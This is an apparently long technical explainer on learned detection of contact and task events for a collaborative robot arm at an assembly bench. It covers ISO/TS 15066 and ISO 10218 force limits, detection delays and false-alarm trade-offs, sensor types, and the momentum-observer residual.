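# Learned Detection of Contact and Task Events for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction

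## Why a robot must know when contact and task events occur

In physical human-robot interaction, a person and a robot touch, or may touch, directly or through an object. In their survey *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Farajtabar and Charbonneau (2024) count handshakes, dancing and rehabilitation exercises as direct contact. Handing over a tool or carrying a load together is indirect contact, because an object links the two partners. Applications include assembly-line work, surgery and assistance for people with disabilities.

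The traditional way to protect people from robots is to keep the two apart, for instance with zones that isolate the robot. That fails when touch is part of the job. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot that only avoids contact may halt or withdraw too often to be useful to the people working with it. This problem is also becoming more common in factories. About 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the *Press Releases* (2026) of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). These figures include robots that never come near a person, but IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* describes robots increasingly working alongside people.

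### Four events at one bench

A seven-joint arm at an assembly bench might pass some parts to a worker and press others into a fixture, which holds them in place for the next operation. An event is a change the arm must respond to, and four events matter here.

The first is a *collision*, in which the robot touches a person or object when the task doesn't require it and the person didn't intend it. For example, the worker bends down for a dropped screw and the robot's forearm hits their shoulder.

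A *guiding push* is contact a worker makes on purpose to steer the arm. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a case from computer disassembly. Something blocked the camera's view, and the robot failed to detect an obstacle in its path. A person saw the problem coming and gave the arm a brief shove. The arm changed its path and reached the goal.

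In the third event, the *worker takes the part*. The gripper should open once the worker has a firm grasp but stay closed after an accidental brush of the fingers.

Finally, the *part is seated* when it reaches its place in the fixture. Many parts snap in, with a flexible feature that bends, stores energy and releases it in a short burst as the part locks. *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies* (Kumar, S and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fitting a lens into a spectacle frame, where an arm that keeps pushing after the snap can break the lens.

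Suppose the arm's sensors register a force of 20 newtons. If the forearm has hit a person's shoulder, the arm should stop. If the worker is steering the arm, it should yield. If the worker has just taken the weight of a two-kilogram part, which is about 20 newtons, the gripper should let go. If the part has hit the lip of the fixture, the arm should keep pushing, since the fit may need that much force. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2025) lists insertion among the tasks that cannot succeed without sustained contact, so an arm that backed away from every force would never seat a part.

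The direction of a force, or the shape of its signal over time, is sometimes enough to identify the event that caused it, but not always. A hand that touches a part from below pushes it upward, as does a hand that lifts it, and Li, Shao and Hsu (2026) show in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* that the two can produce indistinguishable force signals. Inserting a part into a fixture can be ambiguous too. When a robot inserts a shaft with a raised key into a matching slot, a sloped edge may be guiding the shaft in, or the shaft may have struck solid metal. *Force-Based Offset Estimation for Keyed Peg-in-Hole Assembly Using Local Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) describes distinguishing the two from force alone as non-trivial.

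A robot arm must distinguish a person's push from the weight of its load. A controller that treats a downward push as extra weight will add upward force to compensate, and so work against the person. In *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (Jaszczuk, Perdikaris and Figueroa, 2026), three people pushed a seven-joint arm while it carried unknown loads of up to 1.2 kg. A rule based on force thresholds recognised loads without error when nobody was pushing, but it was right only 40.3% of the time when someone pushed along the vertical axis, the direction in which a load also acts. A neural network that combined a quarter of a second of force readings with a 3D camera view was right 90.9% of the time on the same pushes.

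### From contact to response

Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in their survey *Robot Collisions*, divide the handling of a contact into seven phases. The outer two are avoiding the contact beforehand and deciding afterwards whether to resume the task. The five in between lead from contact to response:

1. Detect: has contact occurred, yes or no?
2. Locate (the survey's word is "isolation"): which link of the arm has met something, and if possible at which point?
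3. Identify: how strong is the force, and in which direction does it act?
4. Classify: was the contact accidental or intentional, light or severe, brief, lasting or repeated?
5. React: stop, slow down, retract or become compliant.

One of their experiments shows most of the sequence. A lightweight seven-joint arm was moving three of its joints at top speeds of 50 to 80 degrees per second when a person blocked it by hand at the fourth link. The controller compared each joint's measured torque with the torque that a model of the arm's own motion predicted. The difference crossed its threshold at joints 2 and 4. A force on one link can load only the joints between that link and the base, so the response at joint 4, the outermost to respond, showed that the contact was at the fourth link. The arm then stopped in about 200 milliseconds.

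Stopping is the simplest reaction, but Haddadin and colleagues note that it can leave the robot blocking or constraining the person. Choosing a better reaction requires the fourth step, classifying the contact, which depends on knowledge of the task in a way that detecting, locating and identifying the contact do not. An upward force of twenty newtons at the gripper probably means something different when the arm is holding out a part than when it is pressing one into the fixture. Designers can also use task knowledge to decide when to run a detector. Kumar and colleagues advise running their snap detector only during the final approach, when a snap can occur.

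Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, built the detect and classify steps as two consecutive neural networks. The first detects whether a person is touching the arm, and the second classifies the touch as intentional or accidental. The arm yields to an intentional touch and moves away from an accidental one. The method also worked while the arm was wiping a table, a task that produces its own contact forces. The same five steps apply to other machines. Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin (2017) use them for humanoids in *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids*, where the reaction must also keep the robot on its feet.

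An *event detector* is the program that reads the sensor signals and reports that an event has occurred, which is the first step of the sequence. It also does as much of the fourth step, classifying the event, as its signals permit. The survey's scheme deals with collisions, so a detector for the bench must extend the fourth step to include "worker takes the part" and "part seated".

### Windows, delays and two kinds of error

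A detector cannot judge from a single instant. At each step it reads a *window*, the short stretch of recent signal. Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing*, used windows of 200 milliseconds, which at 200 readings per second hold 40 readings. Imagine a detector with that window on the bench, over ten seconds of work (the times are invented):

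| Time | At the bench | Detector's report | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The gripper begins to press the worker's hand against the fixture | None yet | Start of the event |
| 0.06 s | The force is still rising | "Collision" | *Detection delay* of 60 ms |
| 4 s | A fingertip brushes the part | "Worker has taken the part" | *False alarm*: a report of an event that did not occur |
| 9 s | A part snaps into the fixture | None | *Missed event*: an event without a report |

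When the detector first reports the contact, only 12 of the 40 readings in the window show it, and the other 28 were taken before it began. A longer delay would give the detector more evidence, but the hand would be pressed for longer. The arm also takes time to stop. If it needs another 200 milliseconds after the report, the pressing lasts 260 milliseconds in total. A report of the wrong kind counts as two errors. If the detector had classified the trapped hand as a guiding push, it would have missed a collision and raised a false alarm about a push.

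Detection delays vary widely with what the detector has to decide. Haddadin and colleagues drove an arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 metres per second. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the detection signal came about 5 milliseconds after it began, when the impact was already half over. That signal indicated only that contact had occurred. Hehli and colleagues wanted to identify what the arm had touched, so they took a vote over 8 to 15 successive predictions, which took 127 to 232 milliseconds. That is too slow to soften a hard impact, but the result can still be used to decide whether the arm should keep pressing afterwards.

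When a robot seats a part, its arm keeps moving during any delay. Kumar and colleagues report a latency under 50 milliseconds and recommend insertion speeds of up to 10 millimetres per second. At that speed, the arm travels at most half a millimetre during the delay. At 100 millimetres per second, the fastest speed in their recordings, it would travel up to five millimetres.

Both kinds of error can hurt someone, most obviously a missed collision. If a worker's finger is caught between the part and the fixture, the resistance may look like that of a tight fit, and an arm programmed to overcome resistance will push harder. The hand stays clamped until somebody intervenes. Hehli and colleagues warn more generally that a robot may classify a person as an object and fail to take the necessary precautions.

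False alarms can also cause harm. When the robot detects that a worker has taken a part, it opens its gripper, so if the detection is false, the part falls, perhaps onto a foot. Li and colleagues measured how often simple release rules make this mistake. Twelve people each received ten objects under each of three rules, for 120 handovers per rule. The participants wore blindfolds so that they could not make up for the robot's mistakes; a sighted worker would presumably prevent some of the drops. Three experts judged from video whether the person had a firm grasp when the robot released the object.

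Three rules for releasing an object were each tested in 120 handovers. The first opened the gripper once the force exceeded 1 newton. It tended to let go at first touch and succeeded in 67.5% of handovers. The second waited until the person had taken 80% of the object's weight, with a minimum of 0.5 newtons, and succeeded in 65%. It dropped light objects early and held on to heavy ones until people gave up. The third made the gripper probe with small movements up and down, and succeeded in 97.5%. A hand that only touches the object from below resists the downward movement, while a firm grasp resists both.

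The receivers did not clearly prefer the probing. They gave the 1-newton rule a slightly better usability score, 67.9 out of 100 against 63.5, and one of them complained that the probing sometimes took too long. *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023) suggests that a robot aim for a total transfer time of about half a second to feel natural. Designers sometimes limit the wait with a timer. The robot in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) released the object at a pull of 3 newtons, or automatically after ten seconds without a sufficient pull. The timer ensures that the robot eventually lets go, but the object falls if nobody is holding it at that moment.

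Lowering a threshold generally reduces missed events but increases false alarms, and Haddadin and colleagues call choosing the threshold a major practical problem. Better evidence can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. In simulation, the force-only network of Jaszczuk and colleagues missed 225 of 1,155 samples in which a person was pushing, and raised 29 false alarms. Adding the camera view cut the misses to 50, with 28 false alarms. The force-only network's overall accuracy of 91.5% obscures the fact that it missed almost a fifth of the pushing samples.

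### Learned detectors, readable rules and intelligible motion

An engineer can write a detector's rule by hand, such as "release above 1 newton", but a *learned detector* gets its rule from examples. Someone records and labels the signals from many contacts, and a training procedure adjusts the detector until its outputs match the labels. Hehli and colleagues recorded 255 contacts with a dummy arm, a plastic tube and aluminium profiles. Their detector uses 21 signals over 40 time steps to classify each contact as one of the three materials. On the real robot, it was right 91.1% of the time.

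The detector's rule for turning the 840 numbers into an answer is spread over the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it. In an *interpretable detector*, a person can read the actual decision rule and check it. Adding a second program that explains an opaque detector's output after the fact does not make the detector interpretable, because the program's explanation may differ from the actual rule.

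The probing handover comes close to a readable rule that still adapts to data. It fits two main numbers to about the last second of movement, which measure how strongly the hand resists when the gripper moves up and when it moves down. The gripper opens if, at 99% confidence, the hand could carry half the object's weight and push back with half a newton in either direction. A safety engineer can dispute each term of this rule. For example, half the weight may be too little for a part with sharp edges. But a readable rule isn't necessarily a good one, since the 1-newton threshold was the easiest of the three to read and failed in almost a third of the handovers.

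Robots can also be "intelligible" in a different sense. Pagliarani and colleagues divide behavioural intelligibility into two parts. Motion is *predictable* if someone who knows the task can anticipate it, and *legible* if an observer can tell from the motion what the robot is aiming at. Both can be measured with a model of what people expect. Predictability is the average log-probability per step that the model assigns to the whole movement when the goal is known. Legibility is the probability it assigns to the true goal from the part of the movement seen so far, with more credit for early recognition. The two can conflict, since an exaggerated reach to the left reveals the target sooner but is not how people expect an arm to move.

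All of this concerns what the worker sees, not the rule inside the detector. The probing gripper has a readable rule, but it moves the part up and down in the worker's hands, which may well puzzle someone who has not been told why. An arm with an opaque detector can follow the same smooth path all day, and the worker beside it will anticipate every movement until the first false alarm. Pagliarani and colleagues caution that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many uneventful trials.

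## Set the limits on delay and error

How fast a detector must be and how often it may be wrong depend on how contact affects the body. A 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO/TS 15066, lists how much force and pressure an industrial robot may exert on each region of the body. Most of its content has since moved into ISO 10218-2:2025, *Robotics — Safety requirements*.

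The 2016 limits are still current. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the documents clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found the same values in Annex M of the new standard. The annex is "informative", so it is guidance, not a binding rule. However, the binding text on force limiting refers to it, and another clause now requires integrators to measure contact forces, so in practice an engineer can't ignore it.

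### Force limits by body region

ISO distinguishes *quasi-static contact*, in which the robot can clamp a body part against something else, such as the fixture, from *transient contact*, in which the body part is free to recoil. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), ISO allows twice as much force in a transient contact, which it assumes lasts less than half a second. This increase does not apply to the skull, forehead or face.

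Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce ISO's model of the body. These are the regions most at risk at the bench, with the doubling applied:

| Body region | Clamping limit | Brief-impact limit | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
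| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 35 N/mm | 40 kg |

The clamping limit for a hand, 140 newtons, is roughly the weight of 14 kg. Stiffness is the force needed to compress the tissue by a millimetre. Effective mass is the mass that takes part in the impact, which can differ from the mass of the body part. For example, a man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO counts 2 kg because the upper arm and shoulder recoil with it.

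ISO limits pressure as well as force, because a corner hurts more than a flat surface at the same force. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* gives the limit for the face as 110 newtons per square centimetre. A force of 65 newtons would exceed that limit if the contact area were smaller than about 0.6 square centimetres. An arm with smooth, rounded links could still exceed it while holding a part with a sharp corner.

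### Where the limits come from

Most of the evidence concerns pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 points of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes their probe, which had a flat metal face of 1.4 square centimetres with rounded edges. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the German accident insurers' association had earlier set some initial limits from searches of the injury literature. The Mainz study covered only slow pressing, so ISO took the doubling for brief impacts from other research.

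Zanella and colleagues argue that pain begins at lower loads than even mild injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone. Injury data would be a poor basis for these limits because they come mainly from cadavers, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about bruising in living people.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the ISO limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. They ran impact and pinching tests on 112 people. He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, quote three of the resulting pinching thresholds: 100 newtons for the forearm muscle, 100 for the shoulder muscle and 60 for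 the abdomen. ISO's clamping limits are higher, at 160 newtons for the lower arm, 150 for the upper arm and 110 for the abdomen. Differences in the probes may explain part of the gap, but it is large enough that engineers shouldn't assume the ISO limits include an unstated safety margin.

Other samples are narrow and don't resemble a typical factory workforce. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy men. For robots that bathe patients, He and colleagues reduced the thresholds of Behrens and colleagues to 35% of their original values, or 35 newtons for the forearm.

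Zanella and colleagues point out that existing standards also don't address strain from prolonged or repeated contact. A worker who guides a robot arm by hand all day could stay under every force limit and still end up with a sore shoulder.

ISO said in the 2016 specification that it expected the values to change. Work on a replacement began in June 2025, and DIN, the German standards body, lists the project as *Collaborative Safety*. An engineer calculating a detector's requirements would do well to keep the limits as adjustable inputs.

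### The first blow

ISO converts a force limit into a speed limit by modeling a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has effective mass *mR* and arrives at speed *v*. The body part has mass *mH* and starts at rest, and its tissue acts as a spring of stiffness *k*. As the spring compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. The compression, and therefore the force, is greatest at that moment.

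Momentum is conserved, so the common speed is *v* · *mR* / (*mR* + *mH*). The kinetic energy lost up to that point is ½*mv*², where *m* is the *reduced mass*:

*m* = *mR* · *mH* / (*mR* + *mH*)

All of this energy goes into the spring, which stores *F*²/2*k* at force *F*. Setting the two equal gives the peak force. The time to reach it is a quarter of the period at which the two masses would oscillate on the spring:

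*F* = *v* · √(*m* · *k*)

*t* = (π/2) · √(*m* / *k*)

ISO estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. An arm with 26 kg of moving parts and a two-kilogram part in its gripper would have an effective mass of 15 kg. Let it move at 0.25 metres per second, the most that ISO 10218-2 allows in its "reduced speed" mode. The results are:

| Contact at 0.25 m/s | Peak force | Time to peak | Brief-impact limit |
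|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 52 N | 4 ms | 280 N |
| Chest | 131 N | 33 ms | 280 N |
| Face | 126 N | 11 ms | 65 N |

Suppose a detector needs 12 milliseconds to report a contact. The force on the hand has peaked long before then, and in this model the hand has already bounced clear, after about 9 milliseconds. The force on the chest has reached 71 newtons and peaks 21 milliseconds later. The arm in the blocking experiment of Haddadin and colleagues took about 200 milliseconds to stop, so even on the chest the detector would barely reduce the force of the first impact.

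The peak force is proportional to speed, but the time to reach it doesn't depend on speed, so slowing the robot doesn't give the detector more time. The first impact has to be made safe by limiting speed and mass, or by padding the arm. A pad with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, in series with the tissue, would reduce the peak force on the face from 126 to 43 newtons and delay it to 31 milliseconds, provided the pad is thick enough not to compress fully.

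Without padding, this arm would have to slow to 0.13 metres per second wherever it might hit a face. This could happen at the bench, where a worker who bends down for a dropped screw brings their head level with the arm. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits by body region for a lighter arm, the Franka Emika Panda. Averaged over many postures, the limit was 2.2 metres per second for a free hand but only 0.22 for a face. A robot that can't detect which of the two it might hit has to keep to the lower limit.

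Zanella and colleagues argue convincingly that the ISO speed limit is the same whether or not the collision is elastic, because the force peaks before any bounce. Their argument answers one of the objections in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023), which calls the limit "severely conservative" partly because ISO assumes that the robot and the body don't bounce apart.

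The objection to ISO's estimate of the robot's mass is stronger. The estimate is constant, but a robot's true effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the impact. For the Panda, using the constant estimate cut the average permitted speed to 56–90% of what the posture-dependent mass allowed, depending on the body region. But in some postures the true mass is higher than the estimate, so the ISO speed limit is too high.

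### When a hand cannot escape

A hand caught between the part and the fixture can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues model this by treating the body's mass as infinite, so the reduced mass equals the robot's effective mass. At 0.25 metres per second, the force on a pinned hand would peak at 265 newtons after 22 milliseconds, five times the force on a free hand.

That force is under the brief-impact limit of 280 newtons but far above the clamping limit of 140. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, show that the 2016 specification doesn't make clear whether such a contact is allowed. It first defines the two types of contact by whether the body part can recoil, and later adds how long the contact lasts. A pinned hand that the robot releases quickly fits neither definition. A good detector produces exactly this kind of contact, because it makes the robot back away before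 an impact becomes sustained clamping.

Under the 280-newton limit, the arm could approach the fixture at 0.26 metres per second. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the same speed for a UR10e, a commercial arm. The 140-newton limit halves the permitted speed to 0.13 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues recommend the stricter combination of an immobile body and the clamping limit wherever a person could be trapped. A fast detector does not remove the need to choose between these limits, because at 0.25 metres per second the force passes 140 newtons after only 8 milliseconds.

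A detector is much more useful once the arm has slowed down to push the part into place. At 10 millimetres per second, the highest insertion speed that Kumar and colleagues recommend, the arm has little momentum, and the danger is that its motors keep pushing. If the controller holds that speed, it compresses a trapped hand by another 10 millimetres each second. At a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the force on the hand rises by 750 newtons per second.

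This gives the detector a deadline. Suppose that the arm brakes evenly over a time *T* after the report. It then travels half as far during braking as it would have at full speed, and the greatest tolerable delay is:

*delay* = *F*limit / (*k* · *v*) − *T*/2

With a limit of 140 newtons and a braking time of 200 milliseconds, the delay can be at most 87 milliseconds. The detector in the earlier example reported the trapped hand after 60 milliseconds, which would let the force reach 120 newtons. The vote that Hehli and colleagues used to identify what their arm had touched took at least 127 milliseconds, which would be too slow. At 20 millimetres per second the formula gives a negative delay, so the arm would exceed the limit while braking even if the detector reported the contact instantly.

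Even if the arm stops by the deadline, it could keep squeezing the hand with nearly 140 newtons, so it should also back off.

A cap on motor force protects the hand even when the detector fails. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* describes an arm with a torque limit of 25 newton-metres that would act on a person 0.8 metres away. That limits a steady push to about 31 newtons, although a moving arm could still strike harder at first. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robot, includes a category of small robots that by design cannot exert more than 50 newtons. Ferraro and colleagues note that this is below the pain threshold of every body region in the Mainz study. Such a robot might be too weak for a tight fixture. If seating a part takes more than 140 newtons, a force cap can't both allow the task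 and protect the hand, so the bench needs another safeguard, such as a guard that keeps hands out while the arm presses.

### Requirements for the four events

The detector also needs limits on its errors, which depend on how often each event occurs. Suppose that the bench handles 60 handovers and 60 insertions an hour, and that a hand gets caught once in 1,000 working hours. These figures are invented, and so are the tolerances that follow from them, but the reasoning carries over to a real bench:

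| Event | Greatest delay | Tolerable misses | Tolerable false alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 80 ms | 1 in 100 | 0.025 (one in 40 hours) |
| Guiding push | 100 ms | 1 in 20, if the arm stops instead | 0.1 (one in 10 hours) |
| Worker takes the part | 300 ms | 1 in 50 | 0.01 (one in 100 hours) |
| Part is seated | 50 ms | 1 in 100 | 0.1 (one in 10 hours) |

**Collision.** The trapped-hand case sets the delay limit, with a few milliseconds to spare. If the detector misses one collision in 100, a hand stays trapped undetected once in 100,000 hours. That is once in about 50 years of single-shift work at one bench, or once a year in a factory with 50 benches. The speed and force limits must therefore keep a missed collision from causing serious injury. A low miss rate also doesn't satisfy ISO's separate reliability classes for the hardware and software of safety functions.

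**Guiding push.** At 0.25 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds lets the arm travel 25 millimetres against the worker's hand before it yields. Mistaking the push for a collision is fairly harmless, since the arm stops and the worker pushes again. Missing the push is worse because the arm keeps moving against someone who is trying to redirect it, so the tolerance of 1 in 20 applies only if the arm stops. A false alarm makes the arm yield when nobody is pushing, which can spoil an insertion.

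**Worker takes the part.** A false alarm is the dangerous error here, because it makes the robot release a part that the worker isn't holding. A two-kilogram part that falls one metre lands at 4.4 metres per second, and the limits for contact with the robot don't cover falling parts. One false release in 100 hours means one in 6,000 handovers. The best release rule that Li and colleagues tested failed in 3 of 120 handovers, which would mean 1.5 failures an hour at this bench. Some of those failures may not drop a part, but the rate is so far above one in 100 hours that the bench needs a second safeguard, such as handing parts over just above a padded tray.

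If the detector misses a grasp, the worker usually just tugs, and missing one grasp in 50 would mean slightly more than one tug an hour. A transfer feels natural at about half a second, so a 300-millisecond limit on detection leaves the gripper 200 milliseconds to open.

The snap detector of Kumar and colleagues can detect that a part is seated within the 50-millisecond limit, but the right limit depends on how much extra pressing the part can withstand. Misses mostly damage parts, and false alarms leave them loose in the fixture, so the factory can set the acceptable rates of both errors largely by cost, as long as a force cap still protects any hand in the way.

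### Why false alarms are a safety problem

A limit of one false collision alarm a week is very hard to meet. A detector that runs 200 times a second makes 720,000 decisions an hour. If only one in 100,000 wrongly triggered a stop, the arm would stop about seven times an hour. Requiring several successive decisions to agree would reduce false stops but add delay, and the limit for the trapped hand is only 87 milliseconds.

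False alarms also affect how workers respond to real ones. At the target rate in the table, a worker would experience 25 false collision stops for every real trapped hand. At seven false stops an hour, the worker would experience about 7,000. After a few hundred, the worker could understandably get into the habit of restarting the arm without looking.

The evidence for this concern is partial. Pagliarani and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a robot less when its reliability dropped as they worked with it, and in which the size and sequence of errors also mattered. They don't document workers switching off a detector that stops the robot too often, so that step is an inference, though a reasonable one. The ISO committee evidently takes the broader problem seriously, since Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard includes guidance on preventing people from bypassing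 safeguards at stations where they load and unload parts by hand.

A technician who is tired of false stops might raise the detector's force threshold, which can make the detector unsafe even while it is still on. If a hand is trapped in the fixture and the force is rising by 750 newtons per second, every extra 10 newtons of threshold adds 13 milliseconds of delay. Raising the threshold by 50 newtons would use up three-quarters of the time available.

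## Compute a contact signal from the robot's sensors

The less noise a contact signal has when nothing is touching the arm, the lower the detector's threshold can be. The signal can come from motor current, joint torque, force at the wrist or pressure on the robot's skin, and each of these has weaknesses in bench tests.

### What each sensor registers

Every electric arm already measures its *motor current*. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so the arm can estimate torque without extra hardware. The gearbox between the motor and the joint makes this estimate less reliable. Dou, Onyemelukwe and colleagues (2026) explain in *NeuralActuator* that friction, heat, backlash (play between the gear teeth) and hysteresis make the proportional rule unreliable on low-cost arms. Hysteresis means that the torque depends on the joint's recent history as well as its present state.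 In *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*, Grinberg and Ding (2025) consider current good enough for motors with low gear ratios, but not for more heavily geared ones.

A *joint torque sensor* sits on the output side of the gearbox, so friction in the gears doesn't distort its reading. Grinberg and Ding built one from strain gauges on an aluminium disc, with an average accuracy of 96.4%. Joint torques are less useful for locating a contact. On their two-joint leg, a contact has three unknowns (two components of force and a position along the link), but the joints give only two readings. The seven-joint arm has the same problem near its base, because a push on the second link loads only the first two joints.

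*A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (Saleem, Yuan and Likhachev, 2025) uses joint torques to guide a robot arm past hidden pipes under a sink. It treats the detection of contact as reliable but the estimated location as noisy, because different combinations of location and force can produce similar torques.

A *wrist force-torque sensor* sits between the arm and the gripper, so it measures forces on the gripper and the part but not those further up the arm. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (Dalla Libera, Tosello and colleagues, 2019) describes six-axis force sensors as expensive and highly sensitive to temperature and humidity.

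*Touch-sensitive skin* measures pressure at the point of contact, so the controller doesn't need a model of the arm to interpret the reading. Saleem and colleagues call full-body skins costly and fragile, and Grinberg and Ding say these skins often update slowly.

Gao Yuyu, Yu Xinge and their team published a design for a robotic electronic skin in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2025, as "A neuromorphic robotic electronic skin with active pain and injury perception". According to City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025), intense or persistent pressure triggers a protective reflex without central processing. Such a reflex acts before any program has classified the contact, so it could pull the arm away from a firm guiding push as readily as from a collision.

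The Debrief reports that the skin also sends an "all clear" signal every 75 to 150 seconds when nothing is touching it. If the robot relied on that signal alone to find a dead patch, part of the arm could go unprotected for over a minute. The skin's main weakness is that it can confuse simultaneous touches at several points.

Two of the possible collisions at the bench show how the sensors differ:

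| Sensor | Forearm hits a shoulder | Part pinches a hand against the fixture | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current | Registers | Registers | Gearbox friction, heat, errors in the model of the arm |
| Joint torque | Registers | Registers | Errors in the model of the arm and its load |
| Wrist force and torque | Misses | Registers | Weight and motion of the gripper and part, temperature |
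| Skin on the arm | Registers | Misses, because the hand touches the part | Gaps, damage, several touches at once |

Designers can combine sensors. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) treats a robot hand as touching an object if either its joint torques or its touch sensors indicate contact. This rule misses a contact only when both signals miss it, but it gives a false alarm whenever either one does.

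### The momentum observer

To find a contact in the joint signals, the controller subtracts the torque due to the arm's own weight and motion, which leaves the *residual*. Saleem and colleagues describe the *momentum observer* as the standard way to compute the residual.

The derivation starts from the arm's equation of motion:

*M* · *a* + *C* · *v* + *g* = *τ* + *τ*ext

Here *v* and *a* are the joint velocities and accelerations. *M* is the arm's inertia, which changes with posture. *C* · *v* is the Coriolis and centrifugal torques that moving joints exert on one another, and *g* is the torque due to gravity. On the right, *τ* is the torque from the motors and *τ*ext is the torque from outside contact. For a seven-joint arm, each term is a list of seven numbers, one per joint.

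Rearranging the equation gives *τ*ext directly, but only if the controller has the joint's acceleration. Most arms measure joint position, so software would have to differentiate the readings twice, which greatly amplifies noise. For a joint with an inertia of 1 kg·m², read 1,000 times per second, a scatter of 0.0002° in the position readings becomes about 9 newton-metres (Nm) of torque noise, enough to hide many contacts.

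The observer avoids this by tracking the arm's *generalized momentum*, *p* = *M* · *v*, which requires only velocity. Writing a dot for a rate of change, the product rule gives:

*ṗ* = *M* · *a* + *Ṁ* · *v*

The equation of motion supplies a replacement for *M* · *a*:

*ṗ* = *τ* + *τ*ext − *C* · *v* − *g* + *Ṁ* · *v*

A property of robot dynamics is that *Ṁ* = *C* + *C*ᵀ, where *C*ᵀ is *C* with its rows and columns swapped. The two terms in *C* · *v* cancel:

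*ṗ* = *τ* + *τ*ext + *C*ᵀ · *v* − *g*

The acceleration has dropped out, and *τ*ext is the only unknown. The controller now keeps a running prediction of the momentum, *p̂*, and defines the residual *r* as the gap between the actual and predicted momentum, multiplied by a gain *K*:

*r* = *K* · (*p* − *p̂*)

It updates the prediction with the known torques plus the current residual:

rate of change of *p̂* = *τ* + *C*ᵀ · *v* − *g* + *r*

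Subtracting this from the equation for *ṗ* leaves only *τ*ext − *r*, so:

*ṙ* = *K* · (*τ*ext − *r*)

This is the equation of a first-order low-pass filter. The residual moves towards the external torque at a rate proportional to the difference between them. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026) points out that each joint has its own filter. With a gain of 100 per second, the position noise in the example adds only about 0.5 Nm to the residual.

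### One joint, step by step

Take a single joint with a perfect model and a gain of 100 per second. Someone suddenly pushes with 20 newtons, half a metre from the joint's axis, which makes an external torque of 10 Nm. The residual then rises as:

*r*(*t*) = 10 · (1 − e^(−100*t*))

It crosses a threshold of 4 Nm after 5.1 milliseconds and one of 8 Nm after 16.1 milliseconds. Lower gains stretch these times in proportion:

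| Threshold | Gain 100 per second | Gain 20 per second | Gain 10 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Nm | 5.1 ms | 26 ms | 51 ms |
| 8 Nm | 16.1 ms | 80 ms | 161 ms |
| 9.5 Nm | 30 ms | 150 ms | 300 ms |
| Above 10 Nm | Never | Never | Never |

*Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026) notes that a high gain makes the observer more sensitive to noise and model errors. A low gain delays detection and eventually causes missed contacts, according to *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025). The impact in Haddadin and colleagues' crash test lasted 10 milliseconds. In that time, the residual would reach 63% of a steady external torque at a gain of 100, but less than 10% at a gain of 10.

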